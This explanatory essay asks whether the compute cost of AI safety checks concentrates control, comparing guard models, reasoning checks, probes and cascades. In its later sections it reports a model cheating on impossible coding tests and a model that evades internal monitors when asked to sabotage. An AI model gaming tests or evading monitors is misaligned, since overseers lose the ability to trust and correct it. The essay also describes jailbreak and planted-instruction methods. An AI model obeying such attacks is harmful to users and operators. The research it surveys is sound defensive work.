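# Does the compute cost of AI safety checks concentrate control?

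## What is a compute-heavy safety check, and why might its cost affect who holds control?

A safety check is a computation that examines a request, answer or action for harm while an AI model is in use, and can block, change or report it. Some checks need very little computing power, but others need a great deal, such as a second large model that reads everything the first one writes. Whoever runs the model pays for these checks with every answer. This recurring cost raises the concern that, if safe use of AI depends on checks only a few organisations can afford, those few may end up deciding how everyone else uses it.

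Suppose a company and a hobbyist run the same open-weight language model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The company serves it to many customers from a data centre, while the hobbyist runs it at home on one graphics card. If a regulator requires both to have a second large model review every answer before a user sees it, the company orders more machines. The hobbyist's card may already be full, so the hobbyist would need either a second card or to have the two models take turns on the first.

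The order is invented, but parts of it have real counterparts. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*, which covers two open-weight models, warns that in some contexts developers "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted service. The United States puts little pressure on such models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the government's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models from US companies. China's rules are closer to the invented order. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) defines a service provider as "an organization or individual", so one person who offers a service to the public falls under the same standard as a large platform.

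### What the reviewer might be

Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and performs a round of computation for each one. The compute needed for an answer therefore grows with the number of tokens and the size of the model. A reviewing model also has to run inference, since it must at least read the answer. The check's overhead is this extra compute as a percentage of what the model being checked uses. In a hypothetical case where the model being checked uses 100 units of compute on an answer and the reviewer uses 40, the overhead is 40 percent.

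A guard model is a separate model, usually smaller than the one it checks, that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) distinguishes guards that read the request before the main model starts, which saves the compute of answering a bad one, from guards that read the request and the finished answer together, which gives them more context. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) introduces an open-weight guard that scores each token of the answer as it appears, so the operator can cut the answer off partway. An operator is anyone who runs a model, for themselves or for others, including a hobbyist.

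A reasoning check uses more compute because the model generates tokens of reasoning about a policy before it judges the content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight model of this type, which takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer writes the policy and can change it without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that the model "can be time and compute-intensive". For its own internal version, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the reasoning model checks. This arrangement is a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more.

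At the other extreme is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to each token. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model holds internally, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and later turned them into safety monitors. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters to monitor a model with 501 billion. The probe can be so small because the large model has already done most of the processing. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) makes explicit that the activations must be available without extra computation. The hobbyist, who runs the model, can access them, but someone who only sends requests to a hosted model normally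 cannot.

The regulator in the example has asked for something near the expensive end of this range.

### Paying once and paying every time

Many safeguards are not checks in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes techniques that make the model itself safer during development from techniques that monitor and control it once it is in use. Training a model to refuse harmful requests and removing dangerous material from its training data both belong to development. The developer does this work once, and every copy of the model carries the result, including the one our hobbyist downloads.

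*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a one-time safeguard, filtering text with dangerous biological uses out of the training data. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of later training meant to restore the knowledge. However, the experiments also found that a filtered model can still use harmful knowledge that somebody supplies in the request. A check run when the model is used could in principle catch this, which is one reason one-time safeguards do not end the demand for recurring ones.

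Only recurring costs raise the question of control directly. One-time costs can also concentrate an industry. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how large developers spread the expense of building a model over a growing customer base, which smaller rivals cannot do. But that concerns who can build models, and the hobbyist already has one. A check at every use would add a cost to running the model, which open weights had made feasible for many more people.

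Some safety methods use compute both in training and on each request. OpenAI also trains its main reasoning models on its safety policies, so that they reason about what is safe while they answer. The training happens once, but any tokens the model uses to reason about policy add to the compute for each request. Guard models also run on each request, but someone has to train them first.

### The argument in four claims

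No established literature carries the worry about control from beginning to end. Pieces of it turn up in work on safeguards, on regulation and on market structure. Put together, they make a chain:

1. Good safety checks need a lot of compute.
2. That cost weighs more on small operators than on large ones.
3. Small operators therefore stop running models, skip the check, or rent it from somebody bigger.
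4. Control therefore gathers in few hands.

Each link in the chain can fail, and the following sections test each one. The chain also assumes that something obliges operators to run checks at all. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, an online essay, describes the standard objection to expensive safety measures: a laboratory that pays for them loses business to one that doesn't. If no rule, contract or fear of liability compelled the checks, careful operators would be at a disadvantage, whatever their size.

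Alfano and colleagues write that running a second language model at every step of an agent's work adds so much cost and delay that it is often impractical. Yet their own probe caught more of the harmful passages than the large text-reading monitor they compared it with. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) also presents a small classifier that matches much larger reasoning guards without writing any reasoning. Alternatively, operators can keep the expensive check but use it rarely. In the safety-tax essay's hypothetical example, a check that multiplies the cost of an action by 100 adds roughly 10 percent to the total cost if it is applied to 0.1 percent of actions. This works only if the operator can tell beforehand which actions need the check, and the essay acknowledges that risk might be too widely spread for that.

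*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which concerns firms that modify other people's models, points out that regulatory burdens often fall disproportionately on smaller players. It deals with duties such as testing and incident reporting, so extending the point to compute is an inference. Unlike paperwork, a check that adds a fixed percentage to the compute cost of each answer takes the same share of a hobbyist's bill as of a company's. Any disadvantage for smaller players would have to come from another cost, such as paying for a second graphics card that sits idle most of the day. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, even gives a reason to expect the opposite, though he discusses inference in general rather than safety checks. He argues that when the cost of each use grows relative to the upfront cost of development, economies of scale weaken and smaller players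 may be able to compete.

The hobbyist can realistically quit, skip the check, or rent one. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* expects that high compliance costs could keep some developers out of the market and force others to leave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that users of open models can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. For those who would rather rent, Alibaba Cloud sells a service that screens a model's inputs and outputs and bills by the request. The hobbyist can also rent a model with safeguards included. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, notes that most closed models that developers reach over the internet come with some safety mechanisms built in. A check that needed little enough compute to run at home would give the hobbyist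 a fourth option and break the link between cost and control.

Control might not concentrate even if hobbyists have to buy safety checks from others. A hobbyist loses little if they can switch among twenty interchangeable sellers, but more if they are locked in to one. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) explains why with an economic model in which switching costs weaken the pressure on a vendor to fix its faults. Skipping the check doesn't by itself concentrate control, because just as many people still have models, but it does reduce protection.

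The argument bears on a wider dispute about AI safety and power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) fears that a handful of private companies will come to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by Asawa and Gonzalez, describes one camp that wants tight control of powerful models because they are dangerous, and another that suspects talk of danger serves the leading laboratories. These disagreements are about motives and access. If the chain of four claims holds, the cost of electricity and hardware would concentrate control even without bad motives or restrictions on access.

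### Three things that can centralize

Centralized control here means that one of three activities is concentrated among a few actors: running models, setting the rules that the checks enforce, or verifying that the checks work. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI at the time of use, Ansari (2026) makes a related distinction between monitoring and enforcement, on the one hand, and verification, which gives an outsider grounds to believe what the monitoring reports. Ansari also points out that a model's developer, the party that serves it and the person who uses it are often different.

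The hobbyist's options show how the three can come apart. The table works through them by reasoning from the example.

| The hobbyist... | Who runs the model | Who sets the rules | Who can verify the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives up and uses the company's service | the company | the company | the company, and any auditor it admits |
| switches the reviewer off | the hobbyist | the hobbyist, in effect | nobody, as there is no check |
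| rents a check from a cloud firm | the hobbyist | mostly the cloud firm | the cloud firm; others can only probe it from outside |
| downloads an open reviewer and writes a policy for it | the hobbyist | the hobbyist | anyone can test the reviewer; only the hobbyist knows whether it is switched on |

When operators rent a safety check, its seller decides what their models may say. Counting operators would miss this shift in control, because just as many people run models as before. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that concentrated power does most harm when the people it affects cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. A hobbyist whose rented check blocks a harmless answer could face all four problems.

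Downloading an open reviewer spreads control over the rules among more people again, but the reviewers that take less compute to run can be harder to adapt. Conventional guard models learn their rules in training. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which presents a moderation system for local use, reports that training even small guards often takes more than a million labelled examples and substantial compute, which discourages people from adapting them to local needs. Such a guard may take little compute to run, but it applies someone else's definition of harm. A reasoning check like OpenAI's reads its policy each time it runs, so a hobbyist can rewrite the rules in an afternoon, but the check then uses extra tokens on every answer.

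Verification, in the table's last row, involves two questions, whether a reviewer works well and whether it is actually running on a given machine. ROOST, a partner in the release of OpenAI's reviewer, argues in *a new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that open tools let researchers and developers improve the checks. This helps with the first question but not the second, which a regulator can answer far more easily for one company than for ten thousand hobbyists running machines at home. If the regulator also writes the policy that every reviewer must apply, rule-setting becomes fully centralized, even if every hobbyist can afford the second card.

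## How much compute do today's safety checks use?

The first claim in the chain was that good safety checks need a lot of compute. In published figures, the safeguards that laboratories run against dangerous requests use from about 1 percent to about a quarter as much compute as the model they guard, and some simpler checks use even less. Not all the published figures are directly comparable, because some are percentages of the guarded model's compute and others are percentages of a company's total compute or of the compute used by an older safeguard.

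Most of the tests behind them concern jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Developers usually measure how well a safeguard protects by red-teaming, which means having people try to break it, often for a reward.

### The expensive end

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that using a reviewer about as capable as the main model to read every interaction could double the cost of running the service. This is a rough upper estimate, not a measured cost.

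In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16 percent of total compute in some recent launches. Its internal reasoning check is Safety Reasoner, the in-house counterpart of the open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard. The total includes the check itself, so at that 16 percent share, safety reasoning added about 19 percent to the compute used for everything else (16 divided by 84).

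The 16 percent figure is also a peak. OpenAI often launches a model with stricter policies, uses relatively large amounts of compute to apply them, and adjusts them after seeing which risks appear. Safety Reasoner also evaluates images and videos step by step while OpenAI's models generate them, so the figure may not apply to a text-only service.

Tests of the open-weight version give some idea of how much the extra tokens improve accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests in which each model received several policies at once and an item counted as correct only if the model matched the reference labels on every policy. The larger open model got 46.3 percent right and the smaller one 43.6 percent, against 52.2 percent for Safety Reasoner. The general-purpose open models from which OpenAI built the two scored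 about 32 percent. On ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, the smaller model scored slightly higher than the larger one (79.9 against 79.3 percent). The larger model therefore had little advantage in accuracy in these tests, which helps anyone whose hardware can run only the smaller one.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worth the time for complex risks. Labelled data can therefore replace some of the compute a check needs each time it runs, although somebody has to produce the labels.

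The other limit is that the model is too slow and uses too much compute to run easily on all of a platform's content, which is why OpenAI uses a cascade for Safety Reasoner. In some cases OpenAI also runs the check asynchronously, so the user gets the answer while the check is still running and OpenAI can intervene afterwards. This removes the wait but saves no compute, and a user may see harmful content before the check catches it.

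### What Anthropic's 23.7 percent measured

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on how much compute safety checks use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard made of two guard models. One reads the user's request, and the other scores the answer token by token and can stop it partway. The guard models learn from example conversations that a language model writes using a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

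In the version with a published compute figure, both guards were adapted from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons and added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run it.

The researchers estimated the 23.7 percent figure from token counts and prices. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and multiplied those averages by the prices Anthropic charges developers for each model. The result is a ratio of prices, so it matches the ratio of compute only as far as Anthropic's prices track compute. It also depends on the traffic. Inputs were about 32 times as long as outputs, so nearly all of the guards' cost came from reading what users sent. A service with short prompts and long answers would probably have a lower percentage, because the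 guards mostly read tokens, which costs less than writing them.

With that extra compute, the safeguard cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded in automated tests from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It also refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations.

The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype, not the system with the 23.7 percent compute overhead. An estimated 183 active red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that reliably works across most questions in a dangerous field. But the prototype's guards were adapted from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected, and they refused about 44 percent of the chat service's traffic, which is too much for any business to run it that way.

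### From a quarter to about 1 percent

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported three changes to the design. The first increased the compute needed. Further red-teaming had found weaknesses that arose because each guard saw only one side of the conversation, so the team switched to an exchange classifier, a single guard that reads the answer together with the request. A Haiku-sized model now had to read the answers too, which a smaller model had done before. The new guard used 50 percent more compute than the previous safeguard, measured against the safeguard's own compute rather than the guarded model's.

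The team then arranged two exchange classifiers as a cascade. The cost of a cascade, per exchange, is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and e is the fraction of traffic that the first stage escalates. In Anthropic's cascade the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the first stage costs 0.333 and the second adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, for a total of 0.433. The first stage therefore accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77 percent, of the total, which is the share that the paper reports.

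By this arithmetic the cascade costs 43 percent of what it would cost to run the second stage on everything, a saving of about 2.3 times. The full saving over the single exchange classifier was 5.4 times. Much of the rest came from a newer second-stage model and better software, which the paper credits with a threefold reduction even without the cascade. (Multiplying the two factors gives nearly 7 rather than 5.4, so some of the inputs must be approximate.)

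With 77 percent of the bill going on the first look at mostly innocent traffic, the obvious next step was a cheaper first stage. The team replaced it with a linear probe, the simplest kind of activation probe. At each token t, the probe computes

p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of the main model's activations at that token, from all of its layers. W is an equally long list of weights that the probe learned in training. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results (written Wᵀψₜ) and adds a constant, b. The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

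Two refinements greatly improved accuracy. The team averaged the sums over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, and used a running average afterwards, so that one odd token could not set off an alarm. They also gave more weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The training labels described whole exchanges, so without this weighting the probe would also have learned to flag the harmless openings of some harmful exchanges.

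For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In the final system, the probe screened all traffic and escalated about 5.5 percent of it to a guard model adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict on an escalated exchange combined the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Combining them helped because a probe and a guard model are less likely than two guard models to make the same mistakes. With c₁ close to zero, the cascade formula gives compute use of 0.055 × c₂, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. This again roughly matches the paper's reported result, an eightfold reduction.

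The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Cost (older safeguard = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Vulnerabilities and queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate guards (a later build of the 2025 design) | 100 | 0.0187 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
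| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard model | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In its own summary of the work, Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1 percent "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". That is consistent with the table, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent. However, the system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper than Opus 4.0. The same guard model adds a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model, so the overhead on Sonnet was probably above 1 percent.

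The protection figures are also uncertain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. A second vulnerability would have doubled the rate to about 0.010, higher than the rates for both the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade. The guarded models and the reward scheme also changed between tests. The results are good evidence that using less compute did not destroy the protection, but weak evidence that the system using the least compute is also the strongest. Expert attackers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

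### How far a probe gets on its own

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study from 2025, looked more closely at what an operator loses by reusing the main model's computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They tested the detectors on harmless prompts and on about 6,500 other harmful prompts, including 2,500 from the earlier red-teaming. For comparison, they trained ordinary guard models that used 0.6, 2, 9 and 25 percent as much compute as the guarded model.

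A probe that kept a running average of its scores did about as well as the 2 percent guard. Retraining only the last layer of the main model did better, roughly matching the 25 percent guard. The study lists the compute for these two methods as 0.1 and 4.25 percent, but the numbers are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. Using either method as the first stage of a cascade, with a full-sized guard as the second, cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

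One probe, which averaged over the whole prompt, did worse than the smallest guard model because a short harmful passage in a long text barely changed the average. The retrained layer adds some delay because the main model has to process an extra question at the end of the prompt. The running-average probe adds no delay, and a cascade delays only the inputs it escalates.

The detectors read prompts but not answers. More seriously, nobody had tried to defeat them specifically, since the red-team prompts came from people attacking a different system. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a cascade could give attackers a new weakness to exploit, because a prompt that fools the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one. Red-teamers later attacked a similar design directly in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, so its result is stronger evidence.

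Google DeepMind found comparable savings for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the inference cost, though the margins of error were wide. If a full check by a comparable model doubles the cost of the service, the cascade would add about 2 percent. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also reports that its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence.

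The probe for cyber misuse that Alfano and colleagues built reduced the number of tokens the server produced per second by 0.6 percent with 64 users at once. The team kept the slowdown this small by running the probe on an additional graphics card, which the 0.6 percent does not include. When set to flag at most 5 percent of a challenging set of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while the large text-reading monitor caught 72.7 percent. The team also replayed attacks that had been adapted to the guarded model. Their success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent if every flagged attack is counted as blocked. The attackers had not been working against the probe itself, though, so the doubt about the 2025 detectors applies here too.

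### Checks that run on an ordinary processor

Some checks need no graphics card. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, December 2025) describes a filter that contains no language model. The filter reduces a prompt to its words, gives more weight to distinctive ones, and adds up the evidence for and against an attack. The team collected 30,937 labelled prompts and kept more than 2,000 for testing.

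The filter classified 93.4 percent of the test prompts correctly. It blocked 96.5 percent of the attacks, but also about 13 percent of the harmless prompts, which would drive users away from almost any chat service. Its average completion time in the tests was 47 seconds, compared with about 450 seconds for ShieldGemma, an open guard model from Google.

A 2026 revision of the study, with a new title and partly new authors, put such filters through much harder tests. It scored them by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On attacks from the same sources as the training data, the fastest word-based filter scored 0.964 and took 3.4 milliseconds per prompt. A guard model with 2 billion parameters, trained on the same data, scored 0.974 and took 48.5 milliseconds on a graphics card. Rao and colleagues estimated that a million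 requests would cost $0.17 with the filter and $13.54 with the guard model. This 80-fold gap is rough because they used prices for smaller rented machines than the ones used for the timings. They also assumed that each machine handles one request at a time, whereas a graphics card can process many together.

The word-based filters performed much worse on attacks from unfamiliar sources, where the best of them caught 27 percent. 72 percent of the attacks passed as harmless with high confidence. Such errors undermine a cascade, which escalates only the cases that its first stage scores as uncertain. Adding a small neural model behind a processor-based filter raised the F1 score only from 0.435 to 0.573, with a fifth of the traffic reaching the neural model.

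The neural model scored 0.981 when it read everything, which overstates how well it separated attacks from harmless prompts. Attacks made up 97 percent of this test, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 0.985. The published precision and recall imply that the neural model raised false alarms on about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts.

The result was the opposite when the researchers altered the wording of prompts to hide their meaning. The best processor-based filter still scored 0.948, while the 2-billion-parameter guard fell to 0.687, so more compute did not provide more protection in that case. All of these tests were in English, and the filters judge each prompt by itself, so they can miss an attack spread over several messages.

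### What the figures leave out

The next table expresses the main figures relative to the guarded model's compute. The last column is approximate. Its values for the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade are the published ratios multiplied by 23.7 percent, which assumes that the later build of the older safeguard used about as much compute as the original.

| Check | Published figure | Percentage of what | Rough overhead on the guarded model |
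|---|---|---|---|
| Second model as capable as the first | up to double the cost | the guarded model's cost | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | the older safeguard's cost | 36% |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% | the guarded model's cost, at list prices | 24% |
| Safety Reasoner, at its peak | 16% | OpenAI's total compute | 19% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | the older safeguard's cost | 7% |
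| Constitutional Classifiers++ | about 1% | the compute of Claude Opus 4.0 | 1% |
| Cyber probe of Alfano and colleagues | 0.6% | the server's output per second | under 1%, plus a graphics card |
| Word-based filter | $0.17 per million requests | not a percentage | very small |

Judging by these numbers, the best safeguards needed a lot of compute in early 2025 but no longer do. A safeguard that withstood more than 1,700 hours of attack with an overhead of around 1 percent would have little effect on who can afford to run a model. This conclusion rests on limited evidence and applies only to operators who can read the model's activations and already have a trained probe and guard.

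Most of the figures come from the companies that sell the models. The measurements depend on private traffic and confidential designs, so outsiders cannot easily repeat them. OpenAI has given one peak percentage without a breakdown. Anthropic has published far more, but its headline 1 percent figure is for a different model from the one the system guarded in production.

The strongest results also cover few kinds of harm. Anthropic's classifiers target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the probes from Google DeepMind and from Alfano and colleagues target cyber misuse. An operator may also have to check for fraud, self-harm or harassment. Extra probes use almost no compute, but each may send more traffic to the second stage. If an operator ran ten probes for ten kinds of harm, and each escalated a different 5.5 percent of exchanges, the second stage would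 process 55 percent of all traffic and an overhead of 1 percent would grow to about 10 percent. This is close to a worst case, because one guard model can cover several harms and the flagged cases would overlap. Still, the overhead stays low only if most traffic looks innocent.

Most of the tests concern chat. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teaming used a chatbot and a fixed set of questions, and the later Anthropic tests used much the same method. An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and a check that reads text may have to run at each step. If the check rereads the whole record each time, its work grows much faster than the task does. Over 100 steps of equal length, it reads the equivalent of 5,050 steps. Storing earlier computation avoids most of this repetition, if the operator's software supports it. Probes avoid it altogether because they score each token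 as the main model processes it, but of these studies, only Alfano and colleagues' measured a probe on long agent tasks.

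## Will checks become dearer or cheaper as models improve?

The cost of a check is the compute it needs multiplied by the price of that compute. The price is falling fast, but the amount of compute needed could rise or fall. Anthropic's switch to a probe backed by a guard model reduced that amount sharply within a year. Newer models, though, may be harder to check, which could require a larger checker or one that reasons for longer.

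### Does more reasoning buy more safety?

If every extra token of reasoning made a system safer, the operators with the most compute would always be ahead on safety, however cheap compute became. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning helped two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks. They varied how much the models reasoned before answering, and did not train them against the attacks. The models were defending themselves rather than acting as separate safety checks, but the results probably carry over in part, because a reasoning check is also a model applying a rule while somebody tries to mislead it.

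Many of the tasks were artificial on purpose. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. Longer attacks worked more often, but for an attack of any given size, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most settings when the team hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read. (With very little reasoning, some attacks failed because the model could not even follow the attacker's pattern, so success rose before it fell.)

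Requests for harmful information, by contrast, usually succeeded however much the model reasoned. An attacking program could rephrase each request up to 25 times, and it usually needed only a few attempts. It typically began by removing the malicious intent and asking for general information. Answering the new question often broke no policy, but the automated grader still counted the answer as harmful because it bore on the original request. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to this mismatch rather than to a weakness in the model. Either way, more compute could not settle what the policy forbids. They compare the model to a judge, who applies a clear law better with more time to think but cannot fix a vague one. Somebody has to write the clearer policy, but only once, and any number of operators can then use it.

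More reasoning helped against both a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks and human attackers. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five reasoning settings without knowing which setting they faced. The team then tried each successful prompt at the other four settings.

| Result | Setting 1 (lowest) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
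| Attacks from other settings that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest setting as at the lowest, which is useful but far from an attack rate of zero. Results were nearly the same at settings 2 to 4, and going above setting 3 gave hardly any further protection against copied attacks. Each setting's average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the small differences mean little.

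Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the exercise with 12 open-weight reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they cut it off and made it answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

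One model, QwQ-32B, ignored instructions planted in a document about 35 percent of the time at the lowest limit and about 75 percent at the highest. It kept a secret in its prompt around 60 percent of the time at the lowest limit and 80 percent at the highest. However, Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of plainly harmful requests at every limit, and the other models' refusal rates changed little. The gains came where the prompt spelled out the rule to follow. A reasoning check that is given a written policy is closer to that situation than a chatbot that relies on its training, but only to the extent that the policy settles the case at hand.

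The gains were also expensive, since QwQ-32B's 40 points took 160 times as many reasoning tokens. And they reversed when the researchers judged the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent as its reasoning grew. The explanation is simple probability. If each token has at least a probability p of containing something an attacker wants, the chance that a chain of L tokens contains it somewhere is at least

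1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

Assuming p is 1 in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 1 percent over 100 tokens and 80 percent over 16,000. An operator can remove much of the problem at almost no cost by hiding a check's reasoning from users. This helps less with an agent that calls tools while it reasons, because a harmful step can take effect before the final answer.

The safety gained from a given amount of reasoning also depends on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that model size does not explain the pattern. This could favour large laboratories, which can afford extensive training against attacks. However, the study also suggests that light additional training on attacked data increases the gain from extra compute. If the developer of an open-weight checker does that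 training before release, everyone who downloads the checker benefits.

These results suggest that reasoning is worth paying for when the rule is clear, and that for ambiguous requests the money is better spent on the policy or on training. None of them supports the idea that whoever pays for the longest reasoning will always have the best check.

### Can a weaker model check a stronger one?

The other way to use more compute on checks is to run a larger checker. Whether operators need one depends on how well a smaller checker can monitor a more capable model. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied this using models that write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text before an answer. They built 13 evaluations in which they could establish some fact about a model's behaviour and then test whether a second model, the monitor, could detect it. In one,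 the model received a programming task that was impossible to do honestly. If its program passed the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should have detected it.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything gets zero.

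OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that larger and more capable monitors generally did better when watching GPT-5 Thinking. Monitors also improved when they reasoned for longer, so extra reasoning could partly make up for using a weaker monitor. In tests on a smaller model, o4-mini, extra reasoning improved the monitor's performance faster when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. A monitor that uses little compute can check a model that uses much more, partly because the model's chain of thought contains much of the information the monitor needs. All the monitors were OpenAI models, so some of their success may come from sharing a style with the models they watched.

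The same research found that an operator can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model does nearly as well on the task and is easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute overall, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The extra compute goes to running the guarded model, so the check's own overhead could look low while the total bill went up. A cheaper measure is to ask the model follow-up questions about what it did and let the monitor read the resulting reasoning. This improved detection, and the operator pays only for the cases that need a closer look.

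All of this works only while models reason in text that a monitor can understand, and that condition has weakened. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. According to the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's monitorability is significantly below its predecessor's at most output lengths, so longer outputs do not make up the loss. The online commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* highlights a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

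Astra also behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, and the evasion occurred mostly when testers told the model to evade. But Astra is harder to check, and OpenAI now does more checking, monitoring every external use of the model that involves tools. OpenAI says this comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

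The trend may continue. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers several times and so can do more work without writing anything. Safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would adopt the technique and take it further. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

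If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, operators can read its activations instead. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as a reason Anthropic is doing more work on such methods, noting that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

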